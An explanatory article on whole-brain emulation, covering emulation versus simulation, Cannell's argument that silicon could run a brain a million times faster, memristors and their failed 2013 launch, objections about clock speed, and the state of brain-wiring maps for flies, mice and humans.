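# Whole-brain emulation and the speed of a silicon mind

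## What whole-brain emulation is and what running faster would mean

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into a computer. Researchers would scan the brain's structure in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves as the original did. Popular writing often calls this "uploading". Nobody has done it for a human or even a mouse. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026), the Allen Institute estimated that a human emulation was a few decades away.

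The speed of a brain model depends on the computer running it rather than on the chemistry that sets the pace of a living brain. Some writers argue that existing hardware could run such a model a million times faster than a living brain. If they are right, a general intelligence faster than any person would not require further gains from Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

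Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from two documents. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a roadmap written after a two-day workshop in Oxford, where experts in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing discussed what emulating a brain would require. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) revisits the subject for five species: a worm, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. It estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

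### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, combines them and sends out its own. Each incoming signal slightly raises or lowers the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse about a millisecond long, which travels down an output fibre to other neurons. The junction where the fibre meets the next cell is a synapse. At most synapses, the spike triggers the release of a chemical that raises the next cell's voltage if the synapse is excitatory and lowers it if the synapse is inhibitory.

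Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with use. Neuroscientists call the lasting changes plasticity, a term that also covers the growth of new connections and the pruning of old ones. Plasticity is how a brain learns. It also means that synapses both carry signals and store information. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* includes both roles in its definition of a synapse.

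The usual figure for a human brain is 86 billion neurons. It comes from four male brains, with counts from about 79 to 95 billion. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) questioned how much so small a sample can support. In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, Lent (2025), who co-authored the original count, defended the figure. About 16 billion of these neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, though other studies of the cortex alone have found from 7 to 32 billion. The brain also has roughly as many non-neuronal cells as neurons.

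Estimates of the number of synapses vary more widely. Scientific American gives about 100 trillion, or 10<sup>14</sup>. Schons, who led the 2025 report, says in *Building Brains on a Computer* that 600 synapses per neuron is five to ten times too few, which implies 3,000 to 6,000 per neuron and 260 to 520 trillion in all. Some of the variation comes from how synapses are counted. Every synapse joins two neurons, so a total that includes both inputs and outputs for each neuron has to be halved, as *On human nanoscale synaptome* does.

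*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses a density of 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre for the cortex. Applying that density to the whole brain, which occupies 1 to 1.5 million cubic millimetres, gives a rough ceiling of 0.7 to 1 × 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. The true number is probably lower, because much of the brain consists of nerve fibres with few synapses. A range of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> is about as precise as an estimate can responsibly be.

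### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's software by reproducing the other machine's low-level operations. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the idea to brains. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of description.

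They also give a version in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at step t and I its inputs. The brain changes by a rule f and produces its outputs, O, by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. It simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F also matches the brain's update rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model that only simulates the brain can have an F quite unlike f.

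No model of a brain is likely to meet this standard exactly. Even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, which means that tiny differences in the starting state grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, on which the model's errors must stay below the level of noise that a living brain already tolerates. An emulation could then choose differently from the person it models, as long as the person might have made the same choice under slightly different noise.

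Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model can learn the writer's style and opinions well enough to be convincing on subjects the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory the writer never recorded, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report having none. They differ because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages.

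Everyday usage is looser than this. Schons (2025) calls language models successful brain simulations in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, but denies that they are brain simulators at all in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Neuroscientists also call running any brain model a "simulation", even when its builders copied only some of the causes and guessed the rest.

To settle which models count, the 2025 team defined a "minimal brain emulation". On the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, they require that the model:

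- cover approximately all the neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome, the complete map of which neurons connect to which, synapse by synapse;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons, which have no spatial structure and usually one or two equations each;
- work at the timescale of spikes.

The PDF of the report defines a "whole brain" as 90% of the neurons, while the newer text on the website requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Both thresholds are conventions, but the change matters. A 90% rule based only on neuron count would let a model of a human brain leave out 8.6 billion neurons, more than half the number in the cortex. The volume requirement prevents a model from omitting that much of the cortex.

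A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat its faithfulness, meaning how closely its predictions match a living brain, as a separate measurement. The website's list omits plasticity, so a model with fixed synapses could qualify even though it couldn't form lasting memories. The stricter standard that Schons calls "biologically faithful" adds the growth and pruning of connections, non-neuronal cells, interacting systems of chemical modulators and a virtual body. It also replaces point neurons with multi-compartment neurons, which are divided into connected segments that each have their own voltage.

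The case for a fast artificial intellect depends on an emulation that comes close to the stricter standard. Sandberg and Bostrom rank degrees of success, starting with a parts list and a complete scan. A model with recognisable brain activity, such as a sleeping or waking state, ranks higher, and a model with the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity ranks above that. A copy of one identifiable individual and a copy that could do all the tasks of some human job rank higher still. To count as a general intelligence, an emulation must have at least the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity.

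### How much detail to copy

The phrase "the same internal causes" is incomplete until someone chooses a level of description. The roadmap has eleven levels, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala introduced at the workshop.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information and its processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole areas as functional units, and the links between them |
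| 3. Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Spikes, firing properties and changing synaptic states |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages within each cell |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7. Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene activity |
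| 8. States of protein complexes | Also how proteins assemble into larger units |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where those units sit inside the cell |
| 10. Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Also the positions of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Point neurons belong at level 4 and multi-compartment neurons at level 5. The computation required rises steeply further down the table, while the amount one has to understand falls. Basic mechanics is well understood, but the function of a cortical area mostly isn't.

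In an informal poll in 2007, the workshop's participants mostly favoured levels 4 to 6. Two thought a more abstract model might do, and two thought elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. An informal poll of interested experts shouldn't carry much weight. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider it unresolved which biological details matter.

Whole-brain emulation depends on there being a level of detail below which a model can ignore what happens. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, which means that events on a larger scale don't depend on the fine detail of events on a smaller one. Computers have this property, so someone can emulate an old processor by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its transistors. Turbulent fluids lack it, so predicting the large swirls requires tracking the small ones too. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect,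 a model at any practical level of detail will diverge from the original's causal structure, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation would then be infeasible.

If brains do have a stopping level, builders could emulate one without knowing how it produces thought. They would need a database of the parts at that level and the local rules by which the parts change one another from moment to moment. For example, if synchronised oscillations turn out to bind the features of an object into a single percept, a correct model of the neurons and their connections would oscillate in the same way, even if its builders had never heard of the theory. Emulation is attractive as a route to machine intelligence mainly because it replaces a problem of understanding with one of measurement and engineering.

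Sandberg and Bostrom qualify the claim by saying that builders need some theory to know which data are relevant, and some grasp of high-level behaviour to test whether the model works. Measurement is also a bigger problem than the phrase "a database of the parts" suggests, because a model can have level 6 equations and still rely on guesses for most of its values. In a 2026 review, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues propose grading brain models by how much of the living brain anyone can measure and keep up to date. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes this approach.

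### Running faster

The definition of emulation does not include clock time. The t in the equations counts steps of brain time, and a computer could take a microsecond or a week over each step without changing the sequence of states. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for this when they ask for the same behaviour as the original, "possibly with a speed difference".

The speed-up factor is the number of seconds of brain time a model simulates per second of clock time. A factor of 1 is real time, and anything below 1 is slower than real time. At a factor of 1,000, the model simulates 1,000 hours of brain time, or about 42 days, in one clock hour. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a simplified model of all the human brain's 86 billion neurons, with largely guessed wiring, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips. Schons gives its speed as 1/120 of real time, a factor of about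 0.008, so five minutes of brain time take ten hours to simulate.

High speedup factors leave the computer very little time for each update. Simulations often advance brain time by 0.1 millisecond per update, so running in real time requires 10,000 updates a second. Running 1,000 times faster requires ten million updates a second, which leaves 100 nanoseconds to update all the neurons and synapses. The outside world would also seem slow to the copy. At that speed, a one-second wait for a reply would last nearly 17 minutes in subjective time, meaning time as measured by the copy's own mental events.

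A faster mind is not necessarily a better one. People often do better work with more time, so a fast copy of an ordinary person, with more time to think before a deadline, could look cleverer than the original. But it would reason in the same way and only finish sooner. If the person could not solve a problem in 42 days of work, the copy could not solve it in an hour. A better mind, in the sense that matters here, would reach conclusions that the original could not reach in any amount of time, perhaps because it could consider more at once.

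Running many copies of an emulation is different from running one copy faster. A thousand emulations in real time produce 1,000 hours of thought per clock hour, as does one emulation running 1,000 times faster. The thousand copies could read a thousand long reports in an afternoon. But if a proof takes one person six weeks and each step depends on the one before, they could not finish it in that time. The single faster emulation could do either job. Computer engineers call the total work done per second throughput, and the delay before any one result arrives latency. Extra machines raise throughput almost without limit, since each can host another copy, but they speed up a single copy only as long as the chips can exchange spikes quickly enough.

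## The argument that silicon could think a million times faster

Jacob Cannell gave one of the most concrete versions of the argument in a 2011 online essay, "Fast Minds and Slow Computers". He supposes that neuroscientists fully understand the brain's circuits and that a well-funded engineering team builds an artificial cortex. The cortex has about 10<sup>14</sup> electronic components, one for each synapse, made from roughly $200,000 worth of memory chips. It runs at gigahertz rates, or billions of steps a second, while a neuron needs about a millisecond for each step. The artificial cortex would therefore think about a million times faster than a living one and live through a subjective year roughly every 30 seconds.

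Cannell's proposal differs from whole-brain emulation in that his team would copy the general plan of the cortex rather than one person's wiring, then raise the new mind from infancy in a virtual world. At full speed, a 20-year childhood would take less than 11 minutes. But Cannell points out that graphics chips can't draw a scene at the 60 million frames a second that a mind at full speed would need, so the childhood would have to run far more slowly. Scanning an adult brain would avoid this problem because the adult has already done the learning.

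### Memristors and the $200,000 estimate

Cannell starts from a weakness of ordinary computers. They keep data in memory chips and send it to a separate processor, which can work on only a tiny part of it at a time. A synapse stores its strength and applies it to passing signals in the same place, so a brain can use almost all of its memory at every step. Cannell estimates that a digital circuit that multiplies two numbers precisely, roughly the work of one synapse, may need hundreds of thousands of transistors.

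A memristor, short for "memory resistor", could in principle do that work alone. Its electrical resistance changes when current passes through it and stays at the new value after the power goes off. A small voltage across it produces a current equal to the voltage divided by the resistance, so the memristor in effect multiplies an incoming signal by a stored number. If many memristors feed the same wire, their currents add up, much as a neuron adds up its inputs. Researchers at HP had also found that memristors could perform logic and had designed chips with several layers of them, according to Scientific American's *Flash in the Can?*. A memristor can change its strength as a synapse does, but it can't grow a connection to a different neuron.

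HP expected memristors to compete with flash memory, the kind in phones and memory sticks, so Cannell used flash prices. They stood at about $2 per gigabyte, and Cannell expected them to halve within a few years. The "couple hundred terabytes" in the essay work out at two bytes per synapse:

10<sup>14</sup> synapses × 2 bytes = 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes = 200,000 gigabytes

200,000 gigabytes × $1 per gigabyte = $200,000

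At the 2011 price, the total would have been $400,000. The number of memristors is less certain than the price. Two bytes can represent 65,536 different values, which is a lot for one memristor to store. If each memristor holds a single bit, 200 terabytes would take 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> of them, 16 times as many as Cannell proposed. The proposed 10<sup>14</sup> memristors, at one bit each, would hold only 12.5 terabytes and cost $12,500. The high estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, at two bytes each, would raise the cost to $2 million, but even that is not large for a research project.

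But these are all prices for storage. Flash is cheap partly because huge numbers of memory cells share the same reading circuits, whereas an artificial cortex would need its cells to work simultaneously. It would also need wiring between distant regions and circuits for the neurons. Cannell allowed for some of this and wrote that the complete gigahertz machine might cost millions of dollars.

### What happened to the 2013 forecast

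Cannell's essay repeated HP's expectation that memristor memory would reach the market in 2013. HP had signed an agreement with the chipmaker Hynix to develop it. Stan Williams, who led the research, hoped to see it in consumer products by 2013 at about the price of flash. Engadget reported that Williams stressed this was an aspiration and not a commitment. In Computerwoche's *HP set to release NAND flash replacement in 18 months*, a spokeswoman gave the end of 2013 as a goal and said the schedule wasn't fixed.

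HP and Hynix postponed their planned memristor launch from the summer of 2013 to 2014 at the earliest, according to eeNews Europe's *HP, Hynix delay memristor debut*. By 2014 HP was planning to supply sample chips in 2015 and memory modules in 2016, as *HP the Machine* recorded. The modules were meant for The Machine, a computer that HP was designing around one enormous pool of memory. In 2015 the company decided to use conventional memory instead. "We way over-associated this with the memristor," said its technology chief, Martin Fink (quoted in Engadget, 2015). A year later Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which had inherited the project, dropped its plan to sell The Machine as a complete product, according to The Register's *RIP HPE's The Machine product, 2014-2016* (2016).

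The people involved gave different reasons. Williams blamed economics and timing, and said that any chip factory could make memristors tomorrow, as TechSpot's *HP pushing back memristor technology debut until at least 2014* reported. The company later told The Register that Hynix had invested mostly in ordinary memory, the business that memristors threatened. But Scientific American's *HPE Debuts Its Next-Gen Computer* says the problem was technical, because nobody had worked out how to mass-produce memristors reliable enough to sell. These accounts can all be true, since a factory may be able to make a memristor without being able to make a trillion that work.

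Hewlett Packard Enterprise built a prototype of The Machine with 160 terabytes of conventional memory and no memristors. That is close to the capacity Cannell wanted, so storage was not the obstacle. The prototype's 1,280 processor cores each had to handle 125 gigabytes, whereas in Cannell's design every synapse would do its own computing.

The failed forecast invalidates Cannell's date and the basis for the price, but not the whole argument. Cannell told readers in replies that memristors were not essential and would improve performance perhaps tenfold over ordinary circuit parts. The million-fold speed depended more on better links between chips. With the links then available, Cannell expected a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times at most.

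### Changing the material instead of shrinking the transistors

Cannell treats computing power as the product of two quantities:

work per second = steps per second × work per step

Moore's law mainly increases the work a chip does per step, because more transistors can do more things at once. The argument for a fast silicon mind relies instead on increasing the number of steps per second. On this view, the brain's design already does a lot of work per step, since about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses can act in parallel, but its chemistry limits it to about 1,000 steps a second. That gives a ceiling of 10<sup>17</sup> synaptic operations a second, though the real total is far lower because most neurons are silent most of the time. If engineers could build the same design in a material that allows 10<sup>9</sup> steps a second, the ceiling would rise a millionfold, to 10<sup>23</sup>.

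The argument does not rely on Moore's law to shrink transistors further, because Cannell thought they were already small enough. Chips of the time had features of 32 nanometres, while the gap within a synapse is about 20 nanometres wide and the whole synapse is several times larger. Suppose that memristors sit wherever two sets of wires cross, and that the wires and the gaps between them are each 32 nanometres wide. Each memristor then takes up a square 64 nanometres on a side, and a single layer of 10<sup>14</sup> memristors covers about 0.4 square metres.

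Physicists at Heidelberg University have shown that the idea can work on a very small scale. The Scientist's *Building a Silicon Brain* describes their chip of 384 artificial neurons, which runs about 100,000 times faster than a brain. The project's leader told MIT Technology Review (2009) that an earlier prototype could simulate "a day in a second". A brain has more than 200 million times as many neurons as the chip.

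### Three ratios that measure different things

Writers support the claim of enormous speed with three comparisons between brains and silicon. The comparisons measure different things, so their results are not rival estimates of one quantity.

| Comparison | Brain | Silicon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | 100 to 1,000 times a second | 1 billion times a second | 1 million to 10 million |
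| Signal speed | About 100 metres a second | 200 million metres a second | 2 million |
| Switching rate, allowing 1,000 operations per spike | 100 spikes a second | 1 million runs of 1,000 operations a second | 10,000 |

The switching rate is how often a component can change its state. The ratio of silicon's switching rate to a neuron's is ten times larger if the neuron is assumed to spike 100 times a second rather than 1,000. But firing rates are a poor guide to the pace of thought, because a thought that passes through a chain of neurons depends on how quickly each one responds, and even a neuron that fires once a second can respond to an input within a few milliseconds. One step per millisecond is the fairer baseline, and it gives a ratio of one million.

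Calum Chace, a writer on the future of AI, bases the "two million times" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Two Singularities* (2018) on signal speed. He notes that signals in computers typically travel at 200 million metres a second. Fast nerve fibres carry them at about 100 metres a second. But travel time also depends on distance. At these speeds, a signal crosses 15 centimetres of brain in 1.5 milliseconds and 15 centimetres of computer in 0.75 nanoseconds, which is two million times faster. If the computer fills a hall 30 metres long, the crossing takes 150 nanoseconds and the advantage falls to 10,000 times. The ratio also leaves out the time components take to act on a signal once it arrives. Chace presents two million times as a speed that an emulation could reach, and thinks the first one might well run at the same speed as the brain it came from.

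Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, make a more cautious comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare transistors that switch billions of times a second with unusually fast neurons that spike 100 times a second. They conclude that even if it takes 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of each spike, a machine could do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a human.

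The allowance is for operations that have to happen one after another. Any number of transistors can work side by side without adding to the delay. If T is the brain time taken by one step, N the number of operations that must follow one another to reproduce it, and τ the time each operation takes, then, before adding any time for signals to travel:

speed-up factor = T / (N × τ)

The simple switching comparison sets T at 1 millisecond, N at 1 and τ at 1 nanosecond, which gives a speedup of a million. Yudkowsky and Soares set N at 1,000 and T at 10 milliseconds, the gap between spikes in a neuron that fires 100 times a second. With N at 1,000 but T at 1 millisecond, the speedup would be 1,000.

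In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the book's companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares say the number is meant as a lower bound on how fast the abstract work of human-style thinking could go, not a prediction of what it would take to simulate a neuron down to its chemistry. Their 1,000 operations cover only the information that a spike carries, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about how many transistors that computation would take, but they would be surprised if it required well over 1,000 operations in sequence, because biology tends to compute in parallel. That expectation is reasonable, though nobody has measured N for a neuron in a working emulation.

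### Clock rate and thinking rate

A processor's clock rate is how often its circuits can change, but a useful result may take thousands of ticks. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, makes this objection in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), using timings from Nvidia's A100, a graphics chip that many companies have used for AI. Its clock ticks about every 0.7 nanoseconds. Fetching a number from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. A neural network's basic operation is multiplying two grids of numbers, which takes the A100 at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, however small the grids are. A multiplication large enough to keep the chip fully busy takes about 100 microseconds, or 140,000 ticks.

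Erdil then calculates the speed of a language model with 100 layers, each of which needs two multiplications in sequence. At 100 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, so the model can produce about 50 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, which is not far from human reading speed. The chip can serve many users during the same 20 milliseconds, but no single user gets an answer sooner. For this reason, Erdil prefers to compare brains and machines by throughput.

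The limit of 50 tokens a second comes from economics as much as from physics. If an operator were willing to leave most of the chip idle, and each multiplication took the minimum 4.5 microseconds, the model could produce about 1,100 tokens a second. The 4.5-microsecond minimum is a more serious problem for a brain emulation. If an emulation advanced by 0.1 millisecond at each update, and each update needed just one multiplication on an A100, it could run at most 22 times faster than a biological brain, however many chips shared the work.

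Defenders of the speed argument reply that these delays are specific to general-purpose chips such as the A100, which has to fetch its data and reuse the same circuits for different parts of a network. An engineer who works on AI chips, replying to Erdil, proposes giving every connection in the network its own multiplier, so that no multiplier has to be shared. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, has the equivalent of about 564,000 multipliers, so a network with 175 billion connections would need as much silicon as 310,000 H100s. The engineer estimates that it would run about a million times faster than the brain, but doesn't expect anyone to build it, because slower machines that share their circuits earn more from the same silicon.

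By the same calculation, 10<sup>14</sup> synapses would need as much silicon as 177 million H100s. An H100 contains much besides multipliers, so a purpose-built chip would need less, but the machine would still be vast. Erdil finds that a version with 10<sup>15</sup> multipliers would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes more than 3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a single clock for the whole machine could tick only about 300,000 times a second, or 300 times the brain's rate.

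The engineer answers that large systems don't use a single clock. Thousands of chips could each run on their own clock and exchange data through optical links, starting new work while earlier results were still travelling. Erdil responds that each result would still take about as long to arrive. Erdil is right about the distances when each step in a train of thought depends on the last, although a design that kept most of the traffic between neighbouring chips would have shorter delays.

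The exchange also shows why compact components matter. A layer of 10<sup>14</sup> memristors would cover 0.4 square metres, while 10<sup>14</sup> multipliers at the H100's density would cover nearly 0.2 square kilometres. If digital multipliers are the alternative, the fact that memristors have not arrived weakens the argument more than Cannell allowed.

### The five premises

The argument that emulation could produce a superior intelligence on existing hardware depends on five premises. The writers above don't set them out in this form, but the conclusion needs all of them:

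1. Researchers can map the wiring of a human brain.
2. The map, together with rules for how neurons and synapses behave, is enough to make a working brain.
3. Existing hardware can hold and run the result.
4. Faster components make a proportionally faster mind.
5. A human mind that runs faster is a superior general intelligence.

Cannell's essay argues mainly for the premises about hardware and speed. It assumes an understanding of the brain's circuits, which Cannell described as "not so far off" for the repeating circuit of the cortex. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about what physics allows for any artificial mind, so their argument doesn't require anyone to map a brain. Their figure of 10,000 is therefore not evidence that an emulation is feasible.

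The argument only works if one machine can both hold a brain and run it at the claimed speed, but its defenders tend to use "existing hardware" in two senses. When they discuss whether a machine could hold a brain, they mean chips that people can buy, since large computers already have hundreds of terabytes of memory. When they discuss speed, they mean chips that today's factories could make, because the reply to Erdil depends on dedicated circuits that nobody has built.

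The word "proportionally" also matters, because a mind becomes a million times faster only if everything it has to wait for does too. If 99% of the work in each step becomes a million times faster and the remaining 1% takes as long as before, the whole step becomes only 100 times faster. This premise can still be partly true. An emulation with a speed-up of 1,000 would fall far short of Cannell's million but would get through a year of thinking in less than nine hours. A failure in the premises about the map or the rules would be more serious, because without a working model of a brain there is nothing to speed up.

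## Mapping the wiring of a human brain

The argument for a fast silicon mind starts with a map of a human brain. Researchers have complete wiring maps of worms and fruit flies, but not of any mammal. The difficulty is the range of sizes. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide, and the thinnest axons, the output fibres of neurons, are about 50 nanometres across. Yet a single axon can run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, specialists generally want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. A human brain fills more than a litre, and the mappers have to follow each fibre through it.

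### From tissue to wiring diagram

Mapping a brain's wiring begins with preserving its fine structure. In animals, laboratories do this by pumping chemical fixatives through the blood vessels as they kill the animal, and then they remove the brain. Whole human brains usually reach a laboratory some hours after death, when the fine structure has already begun to decay. The largest human sample so far avoided this problem because it came from living cortex removed during epilepsy surgery. Surgery can't supply a whole brain, so a full scan would require fixing the brain at the moment of death or very soon after.

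Technicians then stain the tissue, usually with heavy metals such as osmium that make cell membranes visible to an electron microscope. Large brains have to be cut into slabs first, because the chemicals soak in slowly and the machines accept only small blocks. Slabs about a millimetre thick work reliably, but clean cuts become harder as the brain gets bigger. A bad cut can destroy the ends of thousands of axons that someone later has to match up across slabs. *Enhanced FIB-SEM systems for large-volume 3D imaging* describes a heated knife that divides fly tissue into much thinner slabs and spoils only about 20 nanometres at each surface, less than the width of the thinnest axon.

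*From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes two ways to take the pictures. Some laboratories cut the tissue into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair, collect them on tape and image them one by one. Others image the top of a solid block, shave off a thin layer and image the newly exposed surface.

Software then aligns the images into a continuous volume. If the images are 20 nanometres apart, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 of them, and a misaligned pair can lead the tracing into the wrong fibre. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best recent programs misalign as few as 0.06% of pairs. At that rate, the axon would still cross about 30 misaligned pairs.

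Neural networks then trace each neuron by working out which voxels belong to it, and they also mark the synapses. People once traced neurons by hand, taking about 11 hours for each one. The networks are far faster, but they sometimes split one neuron into pieces or merge two into one. A split near the base of an axon can cut thousands of synapses off from the rest of their cell.

Human proofreaders correct these errors by scrolling through the images. According to Schons, this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron, which has many more branches. Better software cut the proofreading for the central part of the fly brain from about 2,000 person-years to about 30, according to *Connectomics and the neural basis of behaviour*. Even so, proofreading can account for more than 95% of the cost of a project that uses electron microscopes.

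The finished wiring map is tiny compared with the scan it comes from. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* describes a scan of 26 trillion voxels at one byte each. After more than 50 person-years of proofreading, the map contained about 25,000 neurons and 3 million connections and fitted in a 26-megabyte file, a millionth the size of the scan.

### Electron microscopes, expanded tissue and X-rays

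Electron microscopes are the established tool because electrons have far shorter wavelengths than visible light. One type strips away layers 5 to 20 nanometres thick with an ion beam, which gives equally fine detail in every direction but is slow. The fastest machines split the electron beam into 91 smaller beams that scan side by side, and can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. Maintenance and sample changes reduce the average to between 100 and 200 million. An advanced instrument costs $0.5 million to $10 million.

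Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry, so two kinds of receptor protein can look identical. Expansion microscopy can show both shape and chemistry. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, loosen the proteins and add water. The gel swells evenly and expands the tissue with it. An ordinary light microscope can't separate details closer than about 250 nanometres, but if the tissue swells 16-fold, it can separate points that were originally about 16 nanometres apart. Fluorescent antibodies can then mark particular proteins in the same sample.

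The most complete demonstration is LICONN, short for "light-microscopy-based connectomics", which Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025. They expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours on a standard microscope, at a resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. They traced neurons about as accurately as with electron microscopy.

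Protein barcodes address the tracing errors. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to make mouse neurons produce varying combinations of 18 marker proteins. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2<sup>18</sup>, or about 262,000, possible barcodes. Software can match two pieces of an axon by their barcodes even when the tissue between them is damaged. In a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with barcodes than with a single colour.

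A human brain would need more proteins. With 25 of them there would be about 34 million barcodes, so roughly 2,400 neurons would share each one. Most of those neurons would be far apart and easy to tell from one another. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that about 10 million neurons, or roughly one in 8,000, would have the same barcode as a neuron they connect to. Delivery is a bigger problem than the number of barcodes. The viruses have to infect the brain while it is alive, and one of the better ones for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of the brain's cells.

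X-rays can pass through several millimetres of tissue, so X-ray imaging requires fewer cuts. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of laboratories in Asia and Australia, plans to image a whole human brain at a resolution of 300 nanometres. At one cubic millimetre a minute, the scan would take a little over two years, but the images would be too coarse to show individual synapses. Another X-ray technique, ptychography, reconstructs an image from the way a sample scatters the beam. It has resolved individual synapses at better than 40 nanometres, but only in samples tens of micrometres across.

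The table compares the methods by the time one machine would need for a cubic millimetre, worked out from the reported speeds.

| Method | Approximate resolution | Machine time per mm³ | Enough detail for a wiring map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion-beam electron microscope | 8 nm | 92 years | Yes |
| 91-beam electron microscope | 10 nm, with thicker slices | 2 to 4 months | Yes |
| LICONN | 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth | 9 months | Yes |
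| ExA-SPIM, a fast light microscope for expanded tissue | 250 nm across, 750 nm in depth | 3 minutes per colour | No |
| SYNAPSE X-ray imaging | 300 nm | 1 minute | No |
| X-ray ptychography | Under 40 nm | Years | In tiny samples |

All the methods that take minutes are too coarse. Much of the optimism about mapping a human brain depends on combining the speed of ExA-SPIM with the detail of LICONN, which nobody has done yet.

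### What researchers have mapped so far

| Sample | Neurons | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, 1986 | 302 | Complete |
| Fruit fly larva, 2023 | About 3,000 | Complete |
| Female fruit fly brain, 2024 | 139,255 | Complete |
| Male fruit fly brain and nerve cord, 2026 | 166,691 | Complete |
| Mouse visual cortex, about 1 mm³ | About 120,000 | About 1,700 axons by January 2025 |
| Human temporal cortex, about 1 mm³, 2024 | About 16,000 | 104 cells at first release |

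Tracing the worm's wiring by hand took about a decade. By 2021 researchers could map eight more worms in two years. The map of the female fly brain required 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

The largest complete wiring map is of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from the MRC LMB, the British laboratory that co-led the project, gives a rounded count of 166,700 neurons. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, gives the exact count, which includes sensory neurons' axons. Seven ion-beam microscopes took 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue. Proofreading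 took about 44 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron, which is close to Schons's figure for flies. A human brain has about 15 million times the volume of the imaged tissue.

"Complete" here means that the team traced essentially every neuron it could, not that every synapse is right. The software that detected the synapses had an average precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.81, so about 18% of the contacts it marked were false and it missed about 19% of the real ones. Two neurons with dozens of synapses between them will still show up as strongly connected, but a link of one or two synapses is much less certain. An emulation that depended on weak links would need a more accurate map.

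The mammalian samples are much less finished. The mouse sample comes from MICrONS, a US government programme that began in 2016, and the programme's software found more than 523 million synapses. The human sample is a slab 170 micrometres thick, and imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) of images. Jain, of Google, and Lichtman, a Harvard neuroscientist, estimate that samples of this size are a millionth of a human brain. The 104 proofread cells were less than 1% of the neurons in the human sample, although proofreading has continued since.

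### The whole mouse brain

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons in 500 cubic millimetres. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published a study of what it would take to map a mouse brain. According to Schons's summary of the estimates, imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, produce 500 petabytes of data and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could last 17 years.

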